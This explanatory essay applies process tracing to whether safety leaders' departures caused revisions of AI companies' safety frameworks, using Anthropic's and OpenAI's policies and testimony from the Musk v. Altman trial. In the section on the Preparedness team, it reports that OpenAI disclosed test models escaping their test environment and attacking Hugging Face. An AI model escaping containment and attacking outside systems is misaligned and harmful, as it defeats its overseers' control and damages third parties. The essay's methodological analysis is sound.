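# Did a safety leader's departure cause a policy change? Process tracing and few-case causal inference applied to AI companies

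## The problem: two events, one after the other

Process tracing is a way of testing a causal explanation of a single case. The investigator works out which steps should lie between the supposed cause and the outcome, and looks for evidence of those steps. Political scientists developed the method to study wars, revolutions and elections. It also fits a question that now comes up regularly about artificial intelligence (AI) companies. When a senior person responsible for safety leaves and the company publishes a new version of its safety policy days or weeks later, did the departure cause the new version?

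### Safety frameworks and safety leaders

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 2.2 set one threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests its models for such abilities. If a model comes near a threshold, the policy calls for tighter security to prevent theft and for safeguards on the model's release.

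Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Nine of the frameworks contain capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve include provisions for updates. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the idea, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

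A revision is a new published version of a framework, and it can strengthen some clauses while weakening others. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a given clause has become stronger or weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks and found commitments so vague that a reader could hardly predict what a company would do or check whether it had done what it promised. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

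"Safety leader" is a looser term, covering anyone who runs a team that tests models for danger, researches how to control them or writes the rules for releasing them. At OpenAI it has included Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on controlling smarter-than-human AI, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who headed Preparedness, the team that tracked catastrophic risks. A departure means a resignation, dismissal or reassignment, or the breakup of the leader's team. Reassignments are easy to miss. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, Candela's predecessor, out of the Preparedness post in July 2024 without announcing it. Candela had been gone from the same post for about three weeks before he made it known.

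Two pairs of events fit the pattern closely. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, resigned about two weeks before the company published version 3.0 of its framework on 24 February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development under certain conditions. At OpenAI, Candela disclosed his move on 14 April 2025, and the company published the second version of its framework the next day.

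### Why people infer a cause

Some of the inference comes from events being described close together. Within a few sentences, a brief by AI Coachella Valley (2026) described Anthropic's new policy, then a Pentagon deadline for the company to open its technology to unrestricted military use, then Sharma's resignation "two weeks prior". None of those sentences links the resignation to the policy, but a reader will probably link them anyway.

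People understandably suspect that the departure caused the policy change, because it came first and the person who argued for strict rules is no longer there to defend them. People who leave sometimes encourage that reading. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". So does a series of similar events. OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and gave its leader the title of "chief futurist", according to The Next Web. When Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left later that year, Gizmodo printed a timeline of such exits and compared the job to drumming in Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. In the same article, Gizmodo conceded that there was no direct evidence that the company was cutting back safety procedures to ship products faster.

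Secrecy also adds to the suspicion. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that even from inside, "I could never really tell what we had promised". With so little on record, the order of events may be an outsider's only evidence.

But the same order of events fits other explanations. A rival explanation is another account of the same outcome that the evidence must be weighed against, and Anthropic's revision had one on the day it came out. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". If competition was enough to cause the revision, Anthropic would have made it whether or not Sharma stayed. Causation might also run the other way, with a leader resigning because a revision is coming.

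### Why counting cases does not get far

The standard way to test whether one kind of event causes another is to compare many instances. According to *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology* (Brady, Collier and Seawright, 2006), such comparisons work best when there are many similar units and when researchers either understand the causal pathways well or control them through a randomized experiment. Researchers studying AI companies don't have many similar units, well-understood causal pathways or randomized experiments.

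Twelve is a small number, and the revisions are few as well. Anthropic's online version list (2026) contains nine versions, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in July 2026, which makes eight revisions. These differ in kind, so a table that counts each as one "revision" omits most of what matters about them. Version 2.2 amended a footnote about which insiders a security standard had to guard against, version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, and version 3.2 gave an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to approve outside reviewers.

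An invented example shows how little eight revisions can establish. Suppose three of the eight followed a departure, and two of those three (67%) weakened the framework, compared with one of the other five (20%). If the three weakening revisions were distributed at random among the eight, at least two would follow a departure in 16 of the 56 possible arrangements, so chance alone would produce a difference this large 29% of the time.

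A perfect split, with all three weakening revisions after departures, would occur by chance in only one of 56 random assignments. Even a perfect split wouldn't show that the departures caused the revisions, because departures aren't random. Safety leaders tend to leave when a company is already changing course, and that change may explain the revision by itself. The usual remedy is to adjust for such other factors, but twelve companies are too few to adjust for many. Five yes-or-no factors that an analyst could reasonably include (a rival's new model, a new law, a government contract, a jump in the company's own capabilities and a reorganization) can combine in 32 ways, more than the number of companies. The political scientist Christopher Achen has proposed that a statistical model with more than three explanatory variables is meaningless, a rule that Brady and colleagues read as a plea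 for simple, carefully specified models and not as a precise limit.

Adding cases from other industries, such as drug companies that lost a chief medical officer, doesn't help much either. Political scientists face the same problem when they study social revolutions, of which there have been only about a dozen. Brady and colleagues warn that adding cases may be foolhardy if the new ones differ fundamentally from those that prompted the question.

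### The average and the single case

A larger sample would show whether, on average, companies that lose a safety leader end up with weaker frameworks than they would otherwise have had. That is a different question from whether this departure caused this revision.

Let *A* be the strength of a company's framework after the departure, and *B* the strength it would have had at the same date if the leader had stayed. The effect in that one case is *A* − *B*, and the average effect is the mean of *A* − *B* over all the cases. Nobody can observe *B* for a company whose leader has left, because it is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the supposed cause. A randomized experiment can still estimate the average effect, because the untreated group stands in for the missing *B*s, but it does not recover *B* for any one treated case.

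The average effect of departures can therefore differ from the effect of a single one. If five of ten departures left the framework weaker than it would have been and five left it stronger by the same amount, the average effect would be zero even though every departure made a difference. Departures might also weaken frameworks on average while a particular one changed nothing, because the company had settled the text months before. A legislator deciding whether to protect safety staff from dismissal needs to know the average effect, while a journalist about to write that a resignation led to a weaker policy needs to know the effect of that resignation.

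Political scientists have argued over whether evidence from inside one case can support causal claims. Nathaniel Beck, a sceptic, allowed that it may help to evaluate explanations of singular events but denied that it supports general explanations, which Beck saw as the central task of social science. Brady and colleagues replied with examples from astronomy and epidemiology in which a few telling observations had changed general theories. The disagreement hardly matters for a question about one company in one month, because that question concerns a singular event, where even Beck allowed that such evidence may help.

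### Where the methods come from

American cognitive psychologists began using the term "process tracing" around 1970 for techniques that followed the intermediate steps of a person's thinking to learn what shortcuts people use in making decisions. In 1979 Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, applied it to the study of historical cases. In 1997 Stephen Van Evera added four tests that sort evidence by how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. George and Andrew Bennett gave a fuller account of within-case analysis in a 2005 book on case studies, and David Collier restated the four tests for teaching in 2011.

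Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* (2015) defines the method as developing or testing hypotheses about the mechanisms behind a case's outcome, using evidence of how events inside that case unfolded, followed one another and came together. This is called within-case evidence. For an AI company, it would include drafts, messages, dates and testimony.

A mechanism is the chain of actors and actions by which a cause is said to produce an outcome. Bennett and Checkel explain the idea with an image from George and Bennett's book. Fifty dominoes lie flat on a table, and we want to know whether the first one brought down the last or somebody bumped the table. To find out, we need evidence about what happened in between, such as whether anyone heard the dominoes fall in succession and which way each one lies. In the case of a departure, the chain might be that the leader had been blocking a change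 to the framework, nobody with the same authority objected after the leader left, the drafters put the change in, and the board approved it. The equivalent of a bumped table would be a decision by the chief executive that both drove the leader out and changed the text.

Evidence about what happened between the departure and the policy change doesn't have to be part of the causal chain. Bennett and Checkel compare it to the dye a radiologist injects before a scan, which shows where blood flows without changing the flow. A private message in which a drafter explains why a clause was removed may be the best available evidence of the reason, even though it may have influenced nobody.

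One objection is that the search never ends, because an investigator can always ask for a further step between any two steps. Bennett and Checkel accept that explanations of this kind stay provisional. They also hold that mechanisms are ultimately unobservable, so investigators have to infer them from traces. They answer the objection by arguing that researchers can give defensible reasons for where they stop. An investigation of a dispute about a safety framework rarely needs more detail than who proposed a clause, who opposed it and who had the power to decide.

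Historians worked with single cases long before any of these terms existed, and process tracing relies on their practice of source criticism. Before trusting a document, a historian asks who wrote it, when, for whom, and what reason the writer had to distort the truth. Leopold von Ranke and other German historians made these questions a routine part of historical training in the nineteenth century. Political scientists differ from historians mainly in writing out more of their reasoning. The historian Clayton Roberts thought that spelling out the theory behind each step would hopelessly clog the narrative. Bennett and Checkel would accept a somewhat less readable narrative, because readers can only test a hypothesis that the writer has stated.

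### An early call in Florida

The 2000 American presidential election gave rise to a claim much like the ones about AI companies. Television networks began to project that the Democrat, Al Gore, would win Florida at 7:49 p.m. Eastern time. As the media-criticism group FAIR noted, polls in the state's heavily Republican western panhandle, which is on Central time, were open for another eleven minutes. Turnout there then seemed low, which raised the question of whether the early call had sent supporters of George W. Bush home.

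John Lott, then at Yale Law School, concluded from a large statistical comparison that it had. Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee cited his study and a polling firm's survey for a range of 7,500 to 10,000 lost Republican voters.

Henry Brady instead asked what would have had to happen for those votes to be lost. Each lost voter had to be a Bush supporter who planned to vote in the last eleven minutes before the polls closed, heard the projection in time, and gave up because of it. According to the testimony, there were 361 polling places in the Central time zone. Spread evenly across them, the estimates come to between 21 and 28 lost Republican voters at each one, or roughly two a minute.

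Brady checked the sequence step by step and found that the necessary conditions did not hold. Brady and colleagues regard the statistical claim as effectively ruled out. Rejecting it did not require a larger data set, because an explanation that depends on every step fails when one step fails. Brady could also draw on poll closing times and network broadcasts, which are public. Students of AI companies seldom have that advantage, because the record of who struck a clause from a safety framework, and in which week, normally stays inside the company.

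## Stating the claim and its rivals

Brady could reject the Florida claim because he had worked out what would have to be true of each lost voter. "She left, then they weakened the policy" doesn't specify which act counts as leaving, which part of the policy changed, what the company would otherwise have published, or how much her leaving is supposed to have contributed. An investigator should settle these points before looking for evidence. The checklist in *Process-Tracing Research Designs* (Ricks and Liu 2018) puts five steps before any data collection: stating the hypotheses and their rivals, drawing up a timeline, drawing a graph of the causal steps, listing the choices people could have made instead, and working out what would have followed from them.

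### The cause, the outcome and the contrast

A departure usually consists of several events on different dates. A leader may lose an argument over a clause, give notice, lose access to drafts, hand over the post and finally make the exit public. Candela lost the Preparedness post about three weeks before OpenAI published its new framework, which left some time for the loss of the post to affect the text. The move was disclosed only one day before publication, so the disclosure could hardly have changed more than the publication date.

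Disbanding a team is a different cause from one person's resignation. Colleagues who share that person's views may stay after the resignation and keep objecting. If the company disbands the team, as OpenAI did with Mission Alignment, the leader may stay at the company while objecting is no longer anyone's job.

Researchers can disagree about an effect partly because they have different causes in mind. In *Process Tracing: Defining the Undefinable?* (2021), Clarke points out that Brady examined only the networks' projection that Gore had won Florida, whereas Lott seems to have included an earlier false report that the state's polls had closed. As Clarke reconstructs it, Brady's reasoning implies that Bush lost at most 56 votes, while Lott estimated that he lost at least 7,500. The different causes may explain some of that gap.

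It is also better to define the outcome as a single clause, such as the pledge to pause development, and to describe that clause before trying to explain why it changed. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework was a complete rewrite, so the company might have changed one clause because of a departure and twenty others for unrelated reasons. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, recommends "good snapshots at a series of specific moments". Here that means the clause's wording in the last version before the departure and the first version after it, along with any part the company moved to another document.

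An explanation also needs a contrast, an alternative that did not happen. Collier calls the set of such alternatives the "contrast space". Anthropic could have published no revision in February 2026, published the same revision in the summer, or published a stronger one. Asking why the company published in February rather than in the summer is different from asking why the new version dropped the pledge rather than keeping it. A departure might explain the timing but not the dropped pledge, or the reverse.

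The word "caused" also needs defining, because methodologists disagree, as Clarke notes, about whether a cause has to be necessary for its effect or sufficient for it. The departure was necessary if the company would have kept the clause had the leader stayed. It was sufficient if, in the circumstances, it was bound to lead to the removal. If the departure and a decision to match competitors would each have been enough to get the clause removed, then both were sufficient and neither was necessary.

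A departure can also hasten a change that was coming anyway. Let *t*₁ be the date the company removed the clause, and *t*₀ the date it would have done so if the leader had stayed. If the company would never have removed the clause had the leader stayed, *t*₀ doesn't exist and the departure was necessary for the removal. If *t*₀ is later than *t*₁, the departure hastened the removal by *t*₀ − *t*₁. If the two dates are the same, the departure didn't affect the timing. An investigator can only estimate *t*₀, because it is counterfactual.

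Given these choices, a testable claim about Anthropic might be that Sharma's resignation in February 2026 led the company to drop the pledge to pause from version 3.0, and that if Sharma had stayed, it would have kept the pledge at least until the end of the year. The end of the year is arbitrary, but the claim needs some time limit because few people would care about a resignation that brought the change forward by only a week.

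### From a one-line mechanism to a chain

The claim still lacks an account of how the resignation produced the change. On a minimal conception, a mechanism is whatever connects the cause to the outcome, and a researcher can describe it in one sentence, such as "The departure reduced internal opposition, and that led to a weaker policy." *Process-Tracing Methods* (Beach and Pedersen 2013) argues for a detailed conception, in which a mechanism is a series of parts, each consisting of an entity, such as a person or a committee, engaging in an activity. Beach (2020) adds that the logic connecting each part to the next must be clear, and that researchers who only assume these connections cannot draw causal conclusions.

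Clarke illustrates the difference with Elisabeth Wood's study of El Salvador. Insurgents took over plantations in the 1980s, and the economy came to rely less on primary commodities. The country's elite then became more favourable to democracy and began to bargain with the insurgents, and a transition to democracy followed. These steps do not make clear why a change in the economy should have changed the elite's political preferences. The missing activity is how owners made money. Repressing workers may be the most profitable way to run a plantation, but it works less well in other kinds of business. A researcher who knows this can check whether owners who had moved into other businesses were more willing to compromise than those who had not.

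"Reduced internal opposition" is too vague for an investigator to check. It doesn't specify who opposed the change, whom they persuaded, or what they stopped doing when the leader left. According to Beach, even researchers who break a mechanism into parts usually do it so briefly that readers can't tell which process the study is tracing.

For a departure and a weakened clause, the detailed version could be this chain:

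1. The leader defends the clause. Somebody with influence over the text wants to remove it, the leader objects, and the objection succeeds.
2. The leader leaves, and so loses the access or authority that made the objection count.
3. No successor defends the clause, because the post is empty or because the new holder agrees with the change or lacks the standing to stop it.
4. The drafters remove the clause.
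5. The approvers, such as the chief executive and the board, consent to a text that they would have rejected or sent back while the leader was objecting.

Each step could be false. Sharma led research on safeguards but may have had no say over a pledge to pause development. If the approvers would have signed whatever the drafters sent them, their consent was a formality. Ricks and Liu recommend asking at every step what else the person could plausibly have done and what would have followed. They treat the answers as a guide to which evidence to collect, not as evidence.

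One false step refutes this chain, but the departure could still have led to the revision by another route. Perhaps nobody proposed removing the clause while the leader was there because everyone knew the leader would object. The first step would then be false as written, even though the leader's presence protected the clause. An investigator who suspects this should write it out as a separate chain. That chain will be harder to test, because a proposal nobody made leaves few traces.

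Adding detail also makes a story less probable, even if it sounds more convincing. If each of the five steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is 33% likely. The advantage of the longer version is that evidence can contradict it at any of the five steps.

Beach and Pedersen distinguish tracing a mechanism from the congruence method, in which a researcher checks only whether the cause and the outcome take the values a theory predicts. Their example is Nina Tannenwald's study of the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which found that American officials talked in terms of a taboo in three cases where the government could conceivably have used the weapons and did not. A list of departures followed by weaker policy clauses would be evidence of this kind, because it would leave out what happened between each departure and the change.

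### Five rival explanations

Beach and Pedersen warn that confirming every part of a mechanism does not show that it was the only cause. An investigator therefore has to write out the rival explanations in the same detail.

| Rival explanation | Chain of actors and actions | What the departure changed |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Executives decide to put faster releases first. They cut the leader's budget or authority, and the leader leaves. They also tell the drafters to remove the clause. | Nothing in the framework |
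| Anticipation | Drafters propose removing the clause, and the approvers make it clear that they will agree. The leader finds out and leaves before the company publishes. | Nothing in the framework; the coming revision caused the departure |
| Coincidence | The leader leaves for a job elsewhere. Drafters carrying out a scheduled review conclude that the clause is unworkable and remove it. | Nothing in the framework |
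| Competition or outside pressure | A competitor releases a stronger model, or a government makes a demand. Executives decide that the clause costs too much, the drafters remove it, and the approvers consent. | Nothing, if the leader could not have resisted the pressure |
| Publication signal | The approvers settle the text. News of the departure comes out or is about to, and executives move the publication date in response. | The date, but not the wording |

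Common cause and anticipation can look the same from outside, because in both an unhappy leader leaves a company that is changing course. They differ in what the leader was reacting to. A leader who resigns over a smaller budget, before anyone has touched the framework, fits a common cause, while one who resigns after reading a draft of the revision fits anticipation. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" could fit either explanation.

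Anticipation is further complicated because a leader who knows that a revision is coming may resign publicly to try to stop it, and may partly succeed. The planned revision would then have caused the departure, and the departure would have made the published framework stronger than the draft.

The coincidence explanation also needs a causal chain, because something must have prompted the revision. Routine review is a realistic candidate, since the frameworks provide for updates. A company that revises its framework often will sometimes publish a new version shortly after somebody leaves.

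AI companies were already competing when Anthropic adopted its pledge, so competition in general can't explain why the company dropped it in February 2026 rather than a year earlier. The executive's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" suggests a motive but doesn't explain the timing. An investigator who favours this explanation has to identify a specific change, such as a competitor's launch or the Pentagon's deadline.

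The publication signal is the easiest rival to overlook, and it fits the one-day gap at OpenAI well. If the company had already settled its text and released it on 15 April because Candela's move had become public, a journalist could correctly report that the departure caused the publication. Most readers would wrongly conclude that the departure had changed the policy.

### When two explanations are both true

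Evidence against one rival explanation is evidence for the others only if no two of them can be true together. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that such mutually exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social science, and sorts the relationships between rivals into four types.

- **Exclusive** rivals cannot both be true. Either the approvers had finally settled the wording of the clause before the leader left, or they changed it because the leader had left.
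- **Coincident** rivals can both be true and operate separately. Competition might have led the company to drop the pledge to pause, while the departure led it to soften a rule about testing, and both would have contributed to a weaker framework. (This is different from the coincidence in the table, where the departure contributes nothing.)
- **Congruent** rivals work together. Competition gave the executives a reason to drop the pledge, and the departure removed the person who had been stopping them.
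- **Inclusive** rivals overlap because one extends the other. "Outside pressure caused the revision" already covers "the Pentagon's deadline caused the revision".

The type of relationship between the explanations determines what we can infer from a piece of evidence. If they are exclusive, proof of one disproves the other. If they are congruent, an email in which an executive complains about competitors supports the competition explanation without making it any less likely that the departure also contributed. Zaks re-examined a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France in Sudan. The same evidence led to new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once Zaks allowed for other relationships between the explanations.

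Zaks also proposed rules for calculating with explanations that are not mutually exclusive, and Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, argue that these rules are inconsistent. Under one rule, the probability of finding a clue when two congruent explanations are both true is one minus the product of the probabilities of not finding it under each. If the clue is 50% likely under each explanation, the rule gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. But if one explanation is a special case that the other already implies, both are true whenever the broader one is, so the probability should still be 50%. Bennett and colleagues find a contradiction because they take Zaks's congruent type to include such cases.

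Their own solution is to word the explanations so that they exclude one another, even when they involve the same causes. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, had raised the case of rebels who may act from both greed and grievance. Bennett and colleagues reply that "greed matters" and "grievance matters" are compatible only because neither is a full account of what happened. Their method, applied to the departure and competition, gives at least five accounts:

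- The departure was the main cause, and the company would have dropped the pledge whatever its competitors were doing.
- Competition was the main cause, and the leader could not have saved the pledge or even delayed its removal.
- The company dropped the pledge only because it faced competition and had lost the leader. Either one without the other would have left the pledge in place.
- Competition was enough to end the pledge, and the departure made the removal faster or more complete.
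- Each made the removal more likely independently of the other, and the two together made it more likely still.

Only one of these five accounts can be true, and different evidence bears on each. Evidence that the leader had stopped executives from dropping the pledge a year earlier, under similar competition, would strongly favor the account in which both causes were needed over the one in which the leader was powerless. An executive's remark about competitors would count against the account in which the departure was the main cause, but would do little to distinguish among the other four.

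This mostly resolves the disagreement. Zaks is right that causes often work together, and Bennett and colleagues are right that two different complete accounts of how they did so can't both be true. In practice, though, each added cause multiplies the number of possible accounts, and no procedure guarantees that the list is complete. Bennett and colleagues recommend starting with simple explanations and adding compound ones only if the evidence suggests that they would explain considerably more.

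For safety frameworks, there is a good case for adding, early on, the account in which the departure and competition were both needed. The five-step chain begins with somebody who wants to remove the clause, and competition is an obvious reason to want that. The two causes are therefore more likely to have worked together than the usual question, "Was it the resignation or the market?", implies.

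### How a vague claim survives any evidence

Bennett and colleagues consider claims of the form "*X* matters" too vague to test, because nobody can estimate how likely a piece of evidence would be if such a claim were true. Suppose an investigator believes only that Sharma's resignation "played a role" in Anthropic's decision. The investigator could keep that belief despite each of the following invented findings. If a December draft already lacked the pledge, the investigator could say that Sharma must have been losing influence by then. If a colleague defended the pledge just as firmly after the resignation, the investigator could say that the colleague lacked Sharma's standing. If Sharma said that the pledge was never part of the job, the investigator could say that Sharma's presence must have restrained people anyway.

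Any of these answers might be correct, but each replaces the original claim with a new one while the investigator keeps using the same words. The first answer, for example, changes the cause from the resignation to a loss of influence some months earlier. The specific claim about Anthropic doesn't allow this, because if the approvers had settled in December on a text without the pledge, a resignation in February did not cause them to drop it.

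Under any claim, the probabilities of finding and not finding a December draft without the pledge add up to 100%. If one claim makes finding the draft more likely than its rival does, it must also make not finding it less likely. An investigator who would have counted both results as support for the claim is therefore wrong about at least one of them.

People who defend rival explanations can make the same mistake. "Commercial pressure" is at least as vague as "played a role", because almost any decision by a company with competitors can be attributed to it. A company that attributes a policy revision to the market should have to specify which event influenced whom and which clause it would otherwise have kept, just as a critic who attributes the revision to a resignation should.

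An investigator can still change the claim. Ricks and Liu expect researchers to return to their hypotheses as new data come in, and Bennett and colleagues allow researchers to draw a new explanation from the evidence, provided they compare it with each existing one separately. A December draft may be stronger evidence for anticipation than for the claim that the resignation caused the change, but it doesn't show whether anticipation is a better explanation than a common cause, since executives who had already changed course could have ordered the same draft. It helps to write down and date the claim before the search begins and to keep earlier versions, so that readers can see which findings led to which changes.

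## Finding sources and judging what they are worth

After writing down the claim and the rival explanations, the investigator needs sources. For safety frameworks, the best source on what happened is rarely the best source on why. A company's archive of old versions shows exactly which words changed, but not why. An anonymous employee may know the reasons but may also have a grievance, and readers can't check who is speaking.

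The table lists six kinds of source, starting with those that depend least on anyone's story about why the framework changed.

| Source | Who makes it, when and for whom | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Version history or redline (a copy marking every insertion and deletion) | The company, at publication, for regulators, customers and critics | The wording is reliable, but the company's summary of the changes may play down what it weakened |
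| Archived web page | An outside service, automatically, for anyone | Little slant, but there are gaps between captures |
| Sworn testimony and exhibits | Witnesses, often years later, for a judge and jury; exhibits usually at the time, for colleagues | Lawyers pick witnesses and questions to help one side, and memories fade |
| Company statement | Executives and press officers, within hours or days, for customers, investors and the public | Toward continuity and creditable reasons |
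| Departing employee's letter | The person leaving, within days, for colleagues and the public | Toward principle as the reason for leaving, or toward silence if speaking is costly |
| Anonymous leak | Staff, through a reporter, when it suits them | Toward the leaker's side of an internal dispute |

### Comparing the texts

It is safest to compare the two complete texts first, because summaries of the differences can mislead. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that automatically tracks changes to companies' web pages, compared copies of OpenAI's safety page captured on 2 June and 19 August 2026. Its summary describes the page as newly restructured around three phases called Teach, Test and Share, but the June text already had all three. The three sentences that the service counted as additions appear to be one notice, repeated, that the reader's browser can't play a video.

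The comparison shows one change that might matter. In August the page no longer featured OpenAI's April 2025 post about its updated Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. Newspapers were reporting that same week that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. The post's removal doesn't confirm those reports, because OpenAI had replaced all four featured posts, the oldest of them from May 2024, with newer ones, and a routine refresh explains that just as well.

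The two copies are 78 days apart, so they can't date a change more precisely than that unless details on the page narrow the range. The August copy, captured at 00:06 GMT on 19 August, links to a post dated 18 August. Unless OpenAI backdated the post, that link was at most about a day old. The other changes could have been made at any time since the June copy.

A researcher comparing versions of a policy can also mistake moved text for deleted text. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. If OpenAI moved a clause from the Preparedness Framework to the new document, a researcher who compared only versions of the Preparedness Framework would record a deletion.

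### Testimony under oath

Internal documents and first-hand accounts seldom become public unless somebody sues. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes each man accusing the other of wanting money or control. Trial witnesses risk a perjury charge if they lie, and opposing lawyers can question them, but lawyers also choose which witnesses to call and what to ask. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, the judge had warned that the trial was not about the dangers of AI, so neither side had much reason to ask who edited which safety policy.

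Musk's lawyers called as a witness Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that Campbell described a company growing less focused on research and more on commercial products. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI was going to dissolve her team. She saw no other role there that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left. Campbell knew her own reasons for leaving, so her testimony is good evidence that the end of the team led to her departure, but much weaker evidence of why executives ended the team.

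Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that developing commercial AI products required the kind of computing power Microsoft supplied, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The question presented the jury with a rival explanation, that OpenAI became more commercial because it had to pay for computing. It didn't test her account of how the team ended.

Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 until November 2023, testified in a recorded deposition that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman was telling it. She shared those doubts, so she is a direct witness to them. Her statement that others at the company were copying a dishonest culture rests on what the board heard from people inside the company. She left before OpenAI dissolved any of the safety teams in question, so her testimony can support a claim about how the company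 was run in 2023, but not about why OpenAI later dissolved a particular team.

Press accounts of testimony can introduce errors. According to Piedmont Exedra's trial report, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband its Superalignment team, which Jan Leike had co-led. But a Bloomberg story from May 2024, carried by TechCentral, reported that OpenAI had already dissolved that team after Ilya Sutskever, one of its leaders, left. Campbell may have misspoken, or the reporter may have merged two events. The Bloomberg story deserves more trust on the date because it was written at the time. An investigator who relied on the trial report would date the team's end about seven months late and place it after events that it preceded.

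Accounts of a skipped safety review differ in a more important way. The review body was probably the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described as a joint board with OpenAI that examined new models before release and had reviewed GPT-4. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) dates that description to October 2023. Three versions of what went wrong are in circulation:

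- Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board, and that this was untrue. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, relays this from another outlet's report.
- Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none.
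- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

Murati and Molo were probably describing the same incident, but Murati testified about what Altman told her, while Molo's version adds that the release went ahead unreviewed. Molo asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, to assume that this version was true. Schizer's reply that a board could not accept such conduct is therefore not evidence that the conduct occurred. Kokotajlo's complaint was about Microsoft and Bing, so it doesn't corroborate Murati. Harrison Dupré calls the review board "internal", whereas Microsoft called it joint. If Microsoft was right,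 it may have its own records of which models the board reviewed.

Court exhibits are useful because people usually wrote them before anyone was preparing for trial. Sutskever confirmed in court that he wrote a 2023 memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", as Fortune (2026) reported. He later signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and told the court that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Someone who read only the letter would conclude that he had come to trust Altman again. The memo also had a purpose, which was to persuade the board, so an investigator needs to know why he wrote or signed each document before using it as evidence of what he believed.

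About two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document" had yet emerged. The jury later reached a verdict for OpenAI within two hours. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the defense had argued that Musk sued too late. The jurors may have decided the case on that ground, so the verdict doesn't show whether they believed Campbell, McCauley or Murati.

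### Did the departure happen?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, the company had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But on 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," so anyone studying safety frameworks would need to establish whether the team was disbanded before asking what its loss led to.

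The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) carries the denial at the top, along with an admission that the outlet should have sought comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states the disbanding as fact in an AI-written summary. A researcher who found the story in the newspaper, on The Next Web and in the database might count three sources, but all three go back to one report. Bennett and Checkel warn that checking sources against each other can mislead when most of them have the same origin.

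Retelling also adds mistakes. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* places the decision "weeks" after the Hugging Face disclosure in one sentence and "just days" after it in another, a serious problem for any argument that depends on timing. CTech also calls Denise Dresser, a departing executive, the chief financial officer, while TNW calls her the chief revenue officer. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked her for leading the "revenue organization", so TNW is probably right.

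Much of the dispute is about what "disbanded" means. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for biological and cyber risks, and the Financial Times itself reported that the work was continuing. OpenAI adds that the leaders of this work all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Preparedness may well have ended if a team is a unit with its own head and staff, but it may have survived if a team is a set of people doing related work under one executive.

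The people giving these accounts also had interests. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to avoid headlines about abandoning safety. Brockman described the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", a favorable description of what could be the same change. One of the newspaper's sources complained of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff, which is evidence of how one person saw the mood but not of who reports to whom.

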